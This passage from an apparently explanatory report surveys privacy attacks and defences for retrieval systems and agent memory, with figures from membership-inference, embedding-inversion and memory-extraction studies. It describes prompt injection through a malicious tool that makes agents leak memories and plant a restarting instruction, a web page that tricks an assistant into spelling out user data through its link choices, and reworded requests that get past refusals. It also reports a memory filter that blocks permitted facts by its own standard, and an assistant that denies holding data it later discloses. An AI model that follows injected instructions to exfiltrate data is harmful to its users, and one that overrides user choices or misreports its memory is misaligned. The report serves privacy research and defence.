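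Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, ask five open questions rather than yes-or-no questions, whose answers carry little information. They split each answer into sentences and check each sentence against the document, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. An answer counts in favour of membership if at least one of its sentences follows from the document, and a refusal counts against. This catches paraphrases that similarity measures can miss. If the document gives a dose of 500 mg twice daily and the answer says 1 g per day, few words match, but the answer follows from the document.

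### Reading the error rates

All these attacks produce a score, and the attacker must choose how high it has to be for an item to count as stored. Suppose the insurer tests eight letters. The four in the datastore score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the other four score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The true positive rate is the share of stored letters that the insurer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the other letters that it flags.

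| Flag letters that score above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance in one number, the probability that a random letter from the datastore scores higher than a random letter from outside it. Here that happens in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

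An attack with a good AUC can still be useless. If the insurer tested 10,000 letters, of which 100 were in the datastore, the threshold of 0.55 would correctly flag 75 letters and wrongly flag 2,475. Security researchers therefore measure the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. The Interrogation Attack found between 26% and 91%, depending on the documents and the model. At 26%, the insurer would correctly flag 26 letters and wrongly flag 99. An attack like this is better suited to confirming a suspicion about one person than to searching through thousands. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) records that researchers have also tried S2MIA and the Interrogation Attack on systems that use differential privacy.

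### How the attacks compare

Naseh et al. and Nguyen et al. each reran older attacks on the same three collections of scientific and medical documents, with the same four open models. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the settings each group tested.

| Attack | Queries per document | In its own study | Rerun by Naseh and colleagues | Rerun by Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
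| S2MIA | 1 | 0.765–0.893 | 0.680–0.825 | 0.489–0.726 |
| Mask-based | 1 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.710–0.909 | 0.515–0.891 |
| Interrogation | 30 | 0.927–0.995 | n/a | 0.627–0.930 (5 queries) |
| Five open questions | 5 | 0.757–0.991 | n/a | n/a |

Most of the attacks have their best reported results in the study that introduced them. S2MIA did worse in reruns partly because they left out perplexity. In one of Li and colleagues' own tests, leaving it out lowered the AUC from 0.892 to 0.751. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) found a similar difference for the most direct attack, which asks the system whether a text is in its context. The attack's average AUC was about 0.9 with access to the model's internal scores and 0.8 without. An operator who returns such scores alongside the answers makes these attacks easier.

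Nguyen and colleagues gave the Interrogation Attack five questions, a sixth of the number it was designed for. At a 1% false positive rate, it found no members in 11 of 12 settings. Chance probably explains much of this, because a system that guesses gets all five yes-or-no questions right once in 32 tries, or 3% of the time, so even requiring a perfect score cannot bring the false positive rate down to 1%. Five open questions found between 31% and 91% of members at the same false positive rate.

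S2MIA's success also depends heavily on the data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.577 on a set of trivia questions and 0.895 on questions about Wikipedia passages. Changing the language model or the embedding model mattered less. The AUC ranged from 0.620 to 0.690 across runs of nominally the same configuration, so small differences between models mean little.

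Simple defences work against the older attacks. In Li and colleagues' own tests, paraphrasing the incoming query cut S2MIA's AUC to between 0.51 and 0.61, and telling the model to summarise rather than repeat cut it to between 0.49 and 0.60, although their abstract states that the attack escapes three defences. A GPT-4o classifier that Naseh and colleagues set up flagged 93% of the mask-based queries and 63% of the S2MIA queries, but only 1.2% of the queries from their own attack. Nguyen and colleagues report that a similar classifier caught about 6% of their open questions. A different detector, which looks for queries unusually close to a single document, caught more of these questions but in the worst case also flagged 88% of legitimate queries.

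### Do easy comparisons inflate the results?

An attack can easily pass a membership test if the non-members look different from the members. If the insurer compared letters about diabetes with letters about car accidents, it could sort them by subject without querying the clinic's system. S2MIA is open to this objection because Li and colleagues describe setting its threshold with non-members from "other distributions" than the datastore's.

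In their experiments, they split each dataset at random, put 80% in the datastore and took the non-members from the remaining 20%. Liu, Zhang and Long used the same split, and Naseh and colleagues drew their members and non-members at random from the same collections. A random split creates no systematic difference between the two groups, so the objection does not apply to these studies.

These tests may also be too easy because Naseh and colleagues removed documents that were nearly identical to a non-member, which would have made the labels meaningless. A clinic has many such near-duplicates, because doctors copy old notes into new ones and many patients stop metformin because of nausea. Naseh and colleagues found that once the embedding similarity between a non-member and a document in the datastore passed about 0.9, the non-member's score rose with the similarity. A letter about somebody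 else's numb feet could therefore lead the insurer to the wrong conclusion about Weber. *DCMI* (2025) tries to remove this effect by asking about the document and a slightly altered copy and comparing the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues reran it, its AUC ranged from 0.551 to 0.941.

Other features of the experiments make the attacks look weaker than they would be on private data. The documents were public research papers, and models could answer some of the questions from their training, which produced false positives. This would not happen with Weber's letter, which no model learned about in training. But Naseh and colleagues say that a document of two or three lines may not yield 30 good questions, and Weber's note has only four sentences. The published figures are therefore probably too high for short, repetitive clinical notes, and may be accurate or even low for long, distinctive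 documents such as contracts.

### Telling stored text from the model's own knowledge

An attacker who doesn't have the document faces a different problem. When somebody asks the clinic's system about metformin, the answer mixes patient notes with what the model learned in training, and an outsider can't see which sentence came from where. Chen and colleagues separate the two by asking an ordinary language model the same question:

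1. The attacker sends both systems a request for information on some keywords, followed by a request for context from the retrieved content.
2. Software splits both answers into sentences. For each sentence from the RAG system, it finds the most similar sentence in the ordinary model's answer and records the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another corrects this score. It raises the score if the ordinary model's sentence implies the other, and lowers it if the two contradict each other. Without this step, "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" would count as nearly the same.
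4. A small neural network, trained on examples with labels, uses the score to decide whether the sentence came from the datastore.

"Metformin can cause nausea" would appear in both answers and score high, while "One patient stopped in April because of nausea" would have no close counterpart and score low. If the attacker doesn't know what the datastore is about, the procedure starts with ten broad questions and adds its findings to the next round.

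Chen and colleagues correctly identified 93.55% of the sentences from the datastore on medical conversations, 95.65% on Enron emails and 80% on a collection that mixed several subjects. Using GPT-4o alone to compare the two answers identified 65%, 61% and 60%. The first two percentages match 29 of 31 and 22 of 23 sentences, so the test sets were probably about that small and the results are less precise than they look. To label the training examples, the researchers also compared each sentence with the retrieved passages. An outside attacker cannot see those passages and would have to train the classifier on a substitute datastore, so it might not work as well on the real one. Some invented patients may also be mistaken for real ones, because details that the RAG system makes up will be missing from the ordinary model's answer.

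### Turning embeddings back into text

Embedding inversion is the attempt to reconstruct text from its embedding, a list of numbers that companies often assume is harmless if stolen without the text. In the basic version, the attacker runs a large collection of public text through the same embedding model and trains a language model on the pairs to produce the text from the numbers. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that the mapping between text and embeddings is not one-to-one, because embedding models combine the values for all the words into a single list. Early attacks recovered only about half the words, without their order.

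Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, improved on this by repeatedly revising its guesses. One model, the inverter, writes a first guess from the stolen embedding. The software embeds that guess with the original embedding model. A second model, the corrector, then writes a better guess from the current guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The loop stops when the guess gets no closer to the target. For Weber's note, the first guess might be "A woman came in with pain in her feet", and later rounds might change "pain" to "numbness" and add a date. In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

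In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to newer commercial embedding models. They trained it on about 8.8 million web passages, which took around 62 hours on five graphics cards for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowing up to five corrections. With OpenAI's model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts, 14.4% of Wikipedia sentences and 9.8% of code snippets exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing. With Mistral's model, they recovered 31.6% of the health prompts.

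The first sentence of Weber's note has 76 characters, which is within the range that Elaasar and Lopes tested. But their health texts were questions people had typed to a chatbot, many with stock phrasing, rather than patient records. Weber's name and date of birth are much harder to predict than "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often their models recovered names or numbers, or test how much the models could guess without the embedding. Passages in a real datastore are also usually several times longer. Elaasar and Lopes's results show that embeddings can expose whole sentences, but not how often they would expose a patient's identity.

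Attackers now need much less data. According to *ALGEN* (2025), earlier attacks required between 100,000 and 5 million leaked samples. With ALGEN, the attacker first trains a text generator on public text for an embedding model of their own, then needs only a small leaked sample to calculate a linear transformation that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids training altogether. A language model proposes wordings, and the software keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. This recovers the main content but not necessarily the exact words.

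*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared six inversion attacks and found that all need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is often easy to get, because many operators use commercial models that anyone can query. Attacks without it do much worse. A 2024 attack that trained a substitute model on a few leaked pairs reached ROUGE-L scores of 0.22 and 0.13 on two datasets, below the 0.5 that extraction studies usually count as a leak.

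Someone who steals embeddings may be able to recover text from them even without access to the model that produced them or any matching pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate embeddings between models without such pairs. For one combination of models, the translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any other 99% of the time. A thief could translate stolen embeddings into the format of a model whose embeddings they can already invert, then reconstruct the text. The translations in that test had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct embeddings, so the reconstructed text would probably be less accurate than with direct inversion.

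An operator can't rely on keeping the name of the embedding model secret either. If a system shows which documents it retrieved and the attacker has a copy of the collection, the attacker can run the same query through several candidate models and rule out those that retrieve different documents. Raelijohn and colleagues found that instructions such as "Short answer only" and strings of random letters work well as queries. The method suits public collections such as medical journals, where the sensitive embeddings are those of users' questions, which may describe an illness.

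### What a stolen vector database gives away

Inversion matters only when a thief gets the embeddings without the stored passages. This can happen when a company keeps only embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds, or sends them to an outside search service while the documents stay in-house. Copies of embeddings can also remain in caches and backups after the company deletes the text. Elaasar and Lopes conclude that embeddings need the same access controls and retention limits as the text behind them. Their attack used embeddings they had computed themselves, so it does not show how well inversion works on a database taken from a real company.

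A thief who knows the embedding model can also test for membership. The insurer could embed Weber's letter and look for the same list of numbers in the stolen database. This works best if the insurer splits the letter into the same chunks as the operator did, but a close match would also be informative. The insurer could also embed guesses, such as "Anna Weber has type 2 diabetes" and "Anna Weber has migraine", and see which lies closer to an embedding in the database. If a search service returns exact similarity scores, rather than withholding them or adding noise, anyone with a login can run the same test.

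## Leakage from the long-term memory of agents

An outsider cannot query Anna Weber's own agent the way the insurer could query the clinic's system, because the agent responds only to her. Agents that share one memory among many users are easier to attack, and researchers tried attacking those first.

### Asking a shared agent for other people's requests

Suppose the clinic's doctors share an agent that answers questions about patient records. The agent saves every request with the solution it found, and for each new request it retrieves the most similar old ones as worked examples. One old request might read, "Find an alternative to metformin for Anna Weber, who stopped because of nausea." A receptionist who obtains a list of old requests learns about Weber without opening her record.

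MEXTRA, the attack in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), extracts earlier users' requests from an agent's memory, and the attacker only needs to be able to send the agent requests. The usual method against RAG systems, telling the system to repeat its context, works badly on agents because an agent's prompt also contains descriptions of its tools and tasks, and the instruction does not single out the old requests. Some agents also cannot answer in text. An online shopping agent, for example, can only search and click. MEXTRA's prompts therefore specify the old requests and ask for them in a form that the agent's normal work allows. With the shopping agent, the attacker claimed to have lost the earlier example queries and asked the agent to enter them in the search box.

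The experiments covered two agents, both running on GPT-4o with 200 past requests in memory. EHRAgent writes and runs code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP, in this test, shopped in a simulated online store. For each agent, GPT-4 generated 30 variations of the attack prompt, which extracted 50 requests (25%) from EHRAgent and 26 (13%) from RAP. More than 80% of the prompts made the agent output every request it had retrieved. When the prompts did not specify the output format, the number of extracted requests fell from 26 to 6 for RAP but only from 50 to 36 for EHRAgent, whose code can return text without that instruction.

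The yield also depended on how the agent measured similarity. RAP normally compares embeddings by cosine similarity. EHRAgent uses edit distance, which counts the changes to individual characters that would turn one text into the other. The experimenters tried both measures on both agents, with 30 prompts each time and memories of different sizes:

| Agent and similarity measure | Extracted from 50 requests | Extracted from 200 | Extracted from 500 |
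|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| EHRAgent, cosine similarity | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| RAP, edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| RAP, cosine similarity | 18 | 26 | 34 |

Retrieval by edit distance leaked more at every size, probably because the attack prompts all mean much the same. Their embeddings are therefore close together and retrieve the same records, while differences in length and wording are enough to change the edit distance. An attacker who knows that the agent uses embeddings can get around this by adding topic words. With 50 prompts, adding words such as "furniture" made RAP retrieve 84 different requests instead of 35, although it did not output all of them. Retrieving more records per request also increased the leak, but RAP had trouble reproducing lists of four or more.

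*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* concludes that a larger memory is riskier. Attacks did extract more requests from larger memories, but a smaller share of the total. EHRAgent leaked 62% of a memory of 50 requests and 12% of a memory of 500. A short attack was therefore less likely to expose any one patient in the larger memory. A longer attack would narrow the difference, since the number of requests extracted was still rising steadily at 50 prompts.

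Both agents kept all users' requests in one store. The paper acknowledges that giving each user a separate memory would keep the doctors' requests from the receptionist, but it did not test this because agent frameworks had no standard way to provide separate memories.

### Reaching a memory that only one person can query

Commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do separate users, by tying each person's memory to an identifier. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, got around this separation in July with a malicious tool, meaning an outside service that the agent can call. Suppose Weber has connected her agent to a weather service whose developer wants her data. The attack would run as follows:

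1. Weber asks about the weather, and her agent calls the service. Instead of a forecast, the service returns an instruction to keep calling it and to include the conversation each time. The agent's software adds this reply to working memory, where it continues to influence the model.
2. The next replies contain only a topic, such as diabetes. The software treats each reply as a search query, fetches Weber's memories on that topic and places them in the prompt. The agent then sends them to the service with its next call.
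3. The service chooses new topics whose embeddings are far from those of the memories it has already received.
4. Agent frameworks commonly stop after 5 to 20 tool calls per request. Shortly before that, the service returns a text that gets the agent to answer Weber normally and to keep an instruction that restarts the attack later, even in a new session.

The identifier does not protect Weber's memories because her own agent retrieves them. Sending the instruction before the topics also solves a problem from "Extracting stored documents by asking questions", where the instruction to copy distorted the search for passages.

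Gao and colleagues tested the attack on agents they built themselves, with 200 medical conversations in memory. When users triggered the malicious tool 200 times, it extracted 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5 mini, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with DeepSeek. Three older attacks, which the researchers adapted to work through a tool, extracted at most 30.0% from the GPT-5 mini agent, and MEXTRA extracted 3.0%. With 20 triggers, the new attack extracted 47.0%. If a service uses OAuth 2.1, a common login standard, the attacker can also link the records to the user's identity.

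A user might notice something wrong during the main attack, because only 61.5% of requests to the GPT-5 mini agent received a proper answer, though the share was 84.0% with Gemini. A memory system that filters and summarises retrieved records reduced the extraction rate to 55.0%. The tested agents also retrieved memories automatically for every tool reply, which gave the tool more direct control than it would have over an agent that searches its memory only when the model decides to. Even a non-malicious tool can receive too much private information. Gao and colleagues point out that a request for a medical appointment may pass on health conditions from memory without the user's explicit consent.

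Gao and colleagues' attack shares the name SPORE with a different attack from April, described by Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) in *SPORE*. The April attack targets private data that is already in the model's prompt, for example because the software has retrieved it from memory. Models often refuse to output a bank account number, so the attacker asks for a slightly altered version, which the model treats as less sensitive, and then undoes the alteration.

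For example, if the model adds 2 to one digit of a nine-digit number without revealing which, the attacker has only nine candidates to try. Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the true value was among at most 20 candidates, and needed 5.45 tries on average to find it. Some services also return the most probable alternatives for each word or part of a word the model writes, which lets the attacker work out the original value directly.

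They tested 560 cases involving phone numbers, addresses, passwords and similar data. The table compares their attack with a MEXTRA-style request.

| Model | MEXTRA-style request, one attempt | SPORE, one attempt | SPORE, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 69.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3% | 60.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.4% | 35.0% | 62.9% |
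| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused every plain request (first column), but the other columns show that its refusals depended on the wording. These results don't show that better-trained models have solved the problem. However, Cui and colleagues put the private data into the prompt themselves and had direct access to the model. Someone who wanted Weber's account number would still have to get a request to her agent and receive the reply.

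### Private memory, a stranger's web page and a way out

Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, used the everyday version of Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant, to demonstrate how an outsider can do both. Claude has two forms of memory: a daily summary of recent conversations that goes into every new conversation, and a tool that searches the full history. It can also open web pages, which anyone can write.

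Opening a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, so a model that could open any address could leak private data by putting it in one. Anthropic had foreseen this and let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already opened. Paul controlled a website and arranged its links so that the sequence Claude followed would spell out information about the user. The site looked like a coffee shop's, with what seemed to be a routine security check asking AI assistants to identify their users. Paul's server recorded his name, employer and home town, while the conversation looked ordinary.

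Paul attacked only an account holding Paul's own data, so the demonstration shows that the theft was possible but not how often it would succeed. The attack didn't require a flaw in the memory system, which Paul considers secure. The leak came from combining private memory with untrusted content and an outgoing channel. Anthropic's rule narrowed that channel, but even the choice of which link to open can leak data. Weber's agent combines all three once it reads a stranger's email and can send email itself.

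### Oversharing when nobody attacks

Weber's agent can also reveal her diagnosis to her manager without any malicious instruction. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) used *HEAMS*, a set of tests for agent memory published in November, to measure how often agents make this kind of disclosure. In each of 729 invented tasks, they loaded pieces of personal information into an empty memory and had an agent write an email or chat message to a particular recipient. Labels specified which pieces were appropriate for that recipient and purpose.

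The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. The simplest, called in-context, puts as much of the recent history into the prompt as will fit. Mem0 extracts short facts. Letta uses an agent that edits a small core memory and keeps an archive. HippoRAG 2 builds a graph from the text but returns the original passages. Goel and colleagues built the fifth, MilaMem, for their experiments. A language model judged whether each message was helpful and whether it leaked anything.

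| Memory system | Tasks with at least one leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| In-context | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.7% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

All five systems leaked in most tasks. An agent with no memory wrote a helpful message without leaks more often than an agent with any of the five. HippoRAG 2, which leaked most often, also had the best scores for answering questions about long conversations. Developers who choose a memory system by its accuracy would not learn about the leaks.

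The recall policy is part of what Goel and colleagues call a governance layer, software that checks what enters and leaves a memory system. A small model, GPT-4o mini, examined each retrieved memory and passed sensitive information to the agent only if the task clearly needed it and the recipient should have it. In unclear cases, it withheld the information. The policy reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 57.6% to 31.8% and the share of helpful messages by 4.8 percentage points. Leaks fell from 61.5% to 28.0% in health care tasks, but only from 69.6% to 53.6% in messages to friends. The researchers tested the policy only on MilaMem.

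Some of the remaining leaks may occur because the layer can only pass on or withhold a whole memory. If Weber's agent has stored "late on Friday because of diabetes check-up" as one entry, the policy must either give the agent the diagnosis or withhold the reason for the message. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove one fact and keep the other.

The percentages probably don't carry over directly to a real assistant. Each task had on average 5.5 labelled pieces of information, and the systems could return up to ten memories, so several systems may have put nearly everything into the prompt. MilaMem drops weak matches, which may explain why it leaked less and left out more of the permitted information. In a memory with thousands of entries, the results would depend more on the retriever and less on the model. Goel and colleagues did not check the labels or the judging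 model against human opinion. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between MilaMem with and without the policy, because the same model judged the same tasks in both cases.

### Checking what goes into memory

A governance layer can also act earlier, when the agent saves information. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem twelve rules, each forbidding one category of information (for example, "Do not retain the user's health information"), and tried to store the same 96 short facts under each rule. Without the layer, MilaMem stored everything. With it, a language model blocked 81 of the 96 attempts to store prohibited facts, but also 164 of the 1,056 attempts to store allowed ones.

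When the rule concerned something other than health, the model still mistakenly blocked half of the health facts, and it blocked 70% of the permitted facts about government identity documents. It seems to have followed its own standard of sensitivity rather than the user's instructions. This may suit Weber when she forgets to mention her employer, but not when she wants the agent to remember her medication.

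The layer can also screen for planted instructions like the one that restarts the attack by Gao and colleagues. When Goel and colleagues put 360 malicious memories into MilaMem and asked related questions, the answers followed the planted content in 60.0% of cases. This fell to 15.0% when a model screened memories before storage, 17.8% when it screened them after retrieval, and 11.4% when it did both. The researchers wrote the screening rules using examples from the same test, so the rules might catch fewer attacks of a new kind.

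### What commercial assistants store and what users can see

The five systems in *HEAMS* ran in a laboratory. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika through their consumer websites. In June and July 2026 they held about 3,800 conversations from free accounts. They created two fictional people, each with 83 attributes ranging from diet and home address to self-harm, and chose values that a model would be unlikely to guess.

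In some accounts, the fictional people mentioned these details while getting help with ordinary tasks, without asking the assistant to remember anything. In others, they pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this", and asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place, and looked for the attributes on the assistant's memory page and in its answers.

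After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%. Memory phrases in pasted text raised the figure for Copilot by 25 percentage points and for Claude by 16. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, after the ordinary conversations, but stored half of them when the pasted text contained memory phrases. If a user pastes a clinic's email that ends with "please remember your appointment", an assistant might therefore save the rest of the email's contents.

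Jarin and colleagues summarise the difference between what assistants store and what users can see as "around 20% on average", which is a difference in percentage points, not the share of stored information that users see. After ordinary conversations, asking about the 83 attributes one at a time revealed, on average, 21.2 percentage points more of them than the memory page did, and 19.0 points more than asking a general question about what the assistant remembered. When the pasted text contained memory phrases, the gaps were 25.5 and 15.9 points.

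Overall, users could see less than half of the stored attributes. ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 attributes that the researchers found using all their methods, and Claude's showed 21 of 26. Gemini and Copilot showed none after the ordinary conversations, although they had stored 28 and 33 respectively. If Weber wanted to remove her diagnosis from one of these assistants, she might not find an entry to delete.

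Users can't reliably find out what an assistant has stored by asking it, either. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a more manipulative prompt. Replika did not reveal health attributes when the researchers asked about them one by one, but did when they gave it a task that needed the information. Goel and colleagues found similar gaps when users asked an agent to report what it had stored on a topic. The answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness, accuracy and related qualities.

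Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored details could reach a third party by email. They used only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own in these experiments. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared in the email the recipient received but not in the conversation that led to it. The leakage rate was 31.9% overall and 10% for identifiers. Of the 83 attributes, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and surgery after a miscarriage.

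This result does not show how often Gemini would reveal such things in everyday emails. The researchers assumed that an adversarial or unintentional prompt had triggered the message, so the test does not separate attacks from accidents. The tasks in the *HEAMS* test contain no attempt at manipulation, so they are closer to Weber asking her agent to write to her manager.

### Why deleted memories come back

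All five commercial assistants still revealed some attributes after users had deleted everything they could. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history and saved memories through each service's controls, then waited 48 hours before asking again. The table shows the share of responses to direct questions about single attributes that contained the correct value. The "before" columns give the results with the saved memory still in place.

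| Assistant | Ordinary conversations, before | After deletion | Pasted memory phrases, before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Replika still gave correct values in 13.4% of responses after ordinary conversations and 17.8% after pasted phrases. ChatGPT's remaining disclosures included a bowel disease and the approval of a work visa. For Copilot, deletion had almost no effect in one case and worked almost completely in the other, possibly because it sometimes took longer than 48 hours, a delay that some providers warn about. Gemini's help pages described an option to delete saved memories, but it was not available to the researchers, so they deleted only the activity history. With two fictional people per assistant,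 small differences mean little, but ChatGPT's figures are too high to be explained by chance.

An outsider can't see where these remnants were. Memory systems with published designs suggest an explanation, which is that one remark leaves many copies. Suppose Weber tells her agent, "I have type 2 diabetes, so keep Friday mornings free for the clinic." Depending on the design, the software may then hold:

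- the sentence itself in a raw log of the conversation;
- a memory entry with an embedding in the search index;
- the agent's reply, which repeats the diagnosis;
- a line in a rolling summary;
- an insight drawn from several entries, such as "Weber has a chronic illness and avoids early meetings".

If Weber later asks the agent to forget her diabetes, the software has to find all of these. A search for "diabetes" will probably find the entry and the reply. It may miss the insight, which doesn't contain the word, and may not cover the summary or the log. If the summary remains, the next conversation can start with the diagnosis in the prompt, and the agent may save it again.

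When a user asks MilaMem to forget something, it retrieves ten likely entries, a small model chooses up to five of them, and the software hides these from future searches. A sixth entry with the same fact would remain visible. The raw log keeps everything, including the hidden entries. MilaMem reports which entries it has hidden, but this does not confirm that no other mention exists. Lineage records (see "Provenance tracking and audit logs") would help by linking each copy to its source.

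Goel and colleagues measured how often such requests succeed. In each of 100 invented histories, a user asked the agent to forget one fact and announced a change to another. They asked the agent about the facts before and after these requests, and counted a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. Without this condition, an agent with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion tests.

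MilaMem made 47% of the facts inaccessible and Letta 19%. Letta's agent could edit its core memory but could not delete archived passages or the conversation history. The other three systems scored zero, largely because of how the researchers had connected them. The in-context system has no delete function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text. Mem0 can delete an entry by its identifier, but the connecting software did not include this function. The zeros therefore apply to requests made in plain language, and a person using Mem0's own controls could do better.

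The test also created new copies of the facts to be deleted, because the software saved ordinary exchanges, including the questions that the researchers asked before the deletion and the agent's answers. The same would happen if Weber asked her agent what it knew about her illness before telling it to forget.

Corrections failed even more often, with success rates between 0.6% and 3.7%. The test was demanding because it asked about facts that depend on the one that had changed. If Weber moves to another clinic, for instance, her agent should also stop giving the old clinic's telephone number. An answer that mentioned both the old and the new value failed. The results therefore show that the systems rarely work out what else has become outdated, but not how well they record a simple correction. Another 2026 benchmark, Bemula, tested only forgetting. Goel and colleagues report that no system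 in it fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests, because the systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked for.

Both *HEAMS* and *FORGETMENOT* judge deletion by what the agent reveals in conversation. A hidden entry passes this test even if its text is still on disk, where a thief or an administrator could read it. Gemini's 0.0% after ordinary conversations means that direct questions no longer brought up the attributes. More manipulative prompts to the same accounts still brought them up in 2.9% of responses.

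## Access controls, filters and rewritten data

The clinic can protect Anna Weber's note before storing it, while searching for passages, or while the model writes an answer. The common defences at these points reduce leaks in tests, but none sets a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn.

### Removing personal details before storage

Redaction software searches each document for names, dates, phone numbers and similar details, and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. The first sentence of Weber's note would become "NAME, born DATE, came in on DATE with numbness in both feet". If the clinic stores only this version, no attack on the datastore can extract her name.

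The drawback is that a doctor who asks what Anna Weber said about metformin will no longer find the note. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences, cites a study in which anonymising names and other entities reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that appear among the k results, by up to 35%. Bodea and colleagues point out that an operator whose search depends on personal details can redact after retrieval instead. The details then stay in the datastore, where a thief can read them.

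Redaction also misses things. In the study Liu and colleagues cite, dynamic anonymisation still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on Enron emails. Even perfect redaction would keep "stopped metformin in April because of nausea", and a colleague who heard Weber complain in April might recognise her.

### Replacing the documents with synthetic text

SAGE, a 2025 method, uses a language model to extract each document's main attributes and write a new passage from them. The system then searches only the new passages. Weber's note might become "A middle-aged patient with type 2 diabetes reports numbness and could not tolerate a common drug".

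*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* ran six attacks against SAGE on Harry Potter and Pokémon texts. SAGE lowered the similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text to 53.1 out of 100, a better result than instructing the model to summarise or to withhold sensitive text. Among larger collections, rewriting 112,000 medical dialogues would cost an estimated $217 and rewriting 517,000 Enron emails an estimated $6,097. Each would take more than ten days. A company could probably afford about one cent per email, although the paper describes such rewriting as prohibitive. Keeping up with new documents may be more difficult than covering the cost.

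Lost detail is a more serious problem, because the model rewrites each document before anyone asks a question. *KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the James Webb Space Telescope that names the manufacturer of certain mirror parts. SAGE's version kept the mirror and the telescope's location but dropped the manufacturer, so the system could not answer a question about it. On open-domain questions, the ROUGE-L score of the system's answers against the correct ones fell from 0.141 with the original text to 0.064 with SAGE, barely above the 0.052 that the model scored without retrieval. Attackers still recovered 31.0% of the text chunks, compared with 70.8% from the original text. Some synthetic collections have a formal privacy guarantee (see "Differential privacy over many questions").

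### Checking permissions before the search

Access control limits who can see the text without changing it, whereas redaction and rewriting change it for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that vector databases initially lacked the controls that relational databases had developed over forty years, and that early releases of several had no authentication.

The simplest arrangement is a separate store for each user. This suits Weber's agent, whose memories all belong to her. At the clinic, each doctor's store would need a copy of every note that the doctor may read, and the clinic would have to update all the copies whenever a note changed. The alternative is one shared index in which each passage is labeled with its permitted readers.

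Suppose a doctor and a receptionist use the same index, and both ask about treatment options for a diabetic patient who cannot tolerate metformin. The system returns two passages.

| Passage | Permitted readers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on the side effects of metformin | Everyone | 0.96 |
| Weber's note: stopped metformin, nausea | Doctors | 0.94 |
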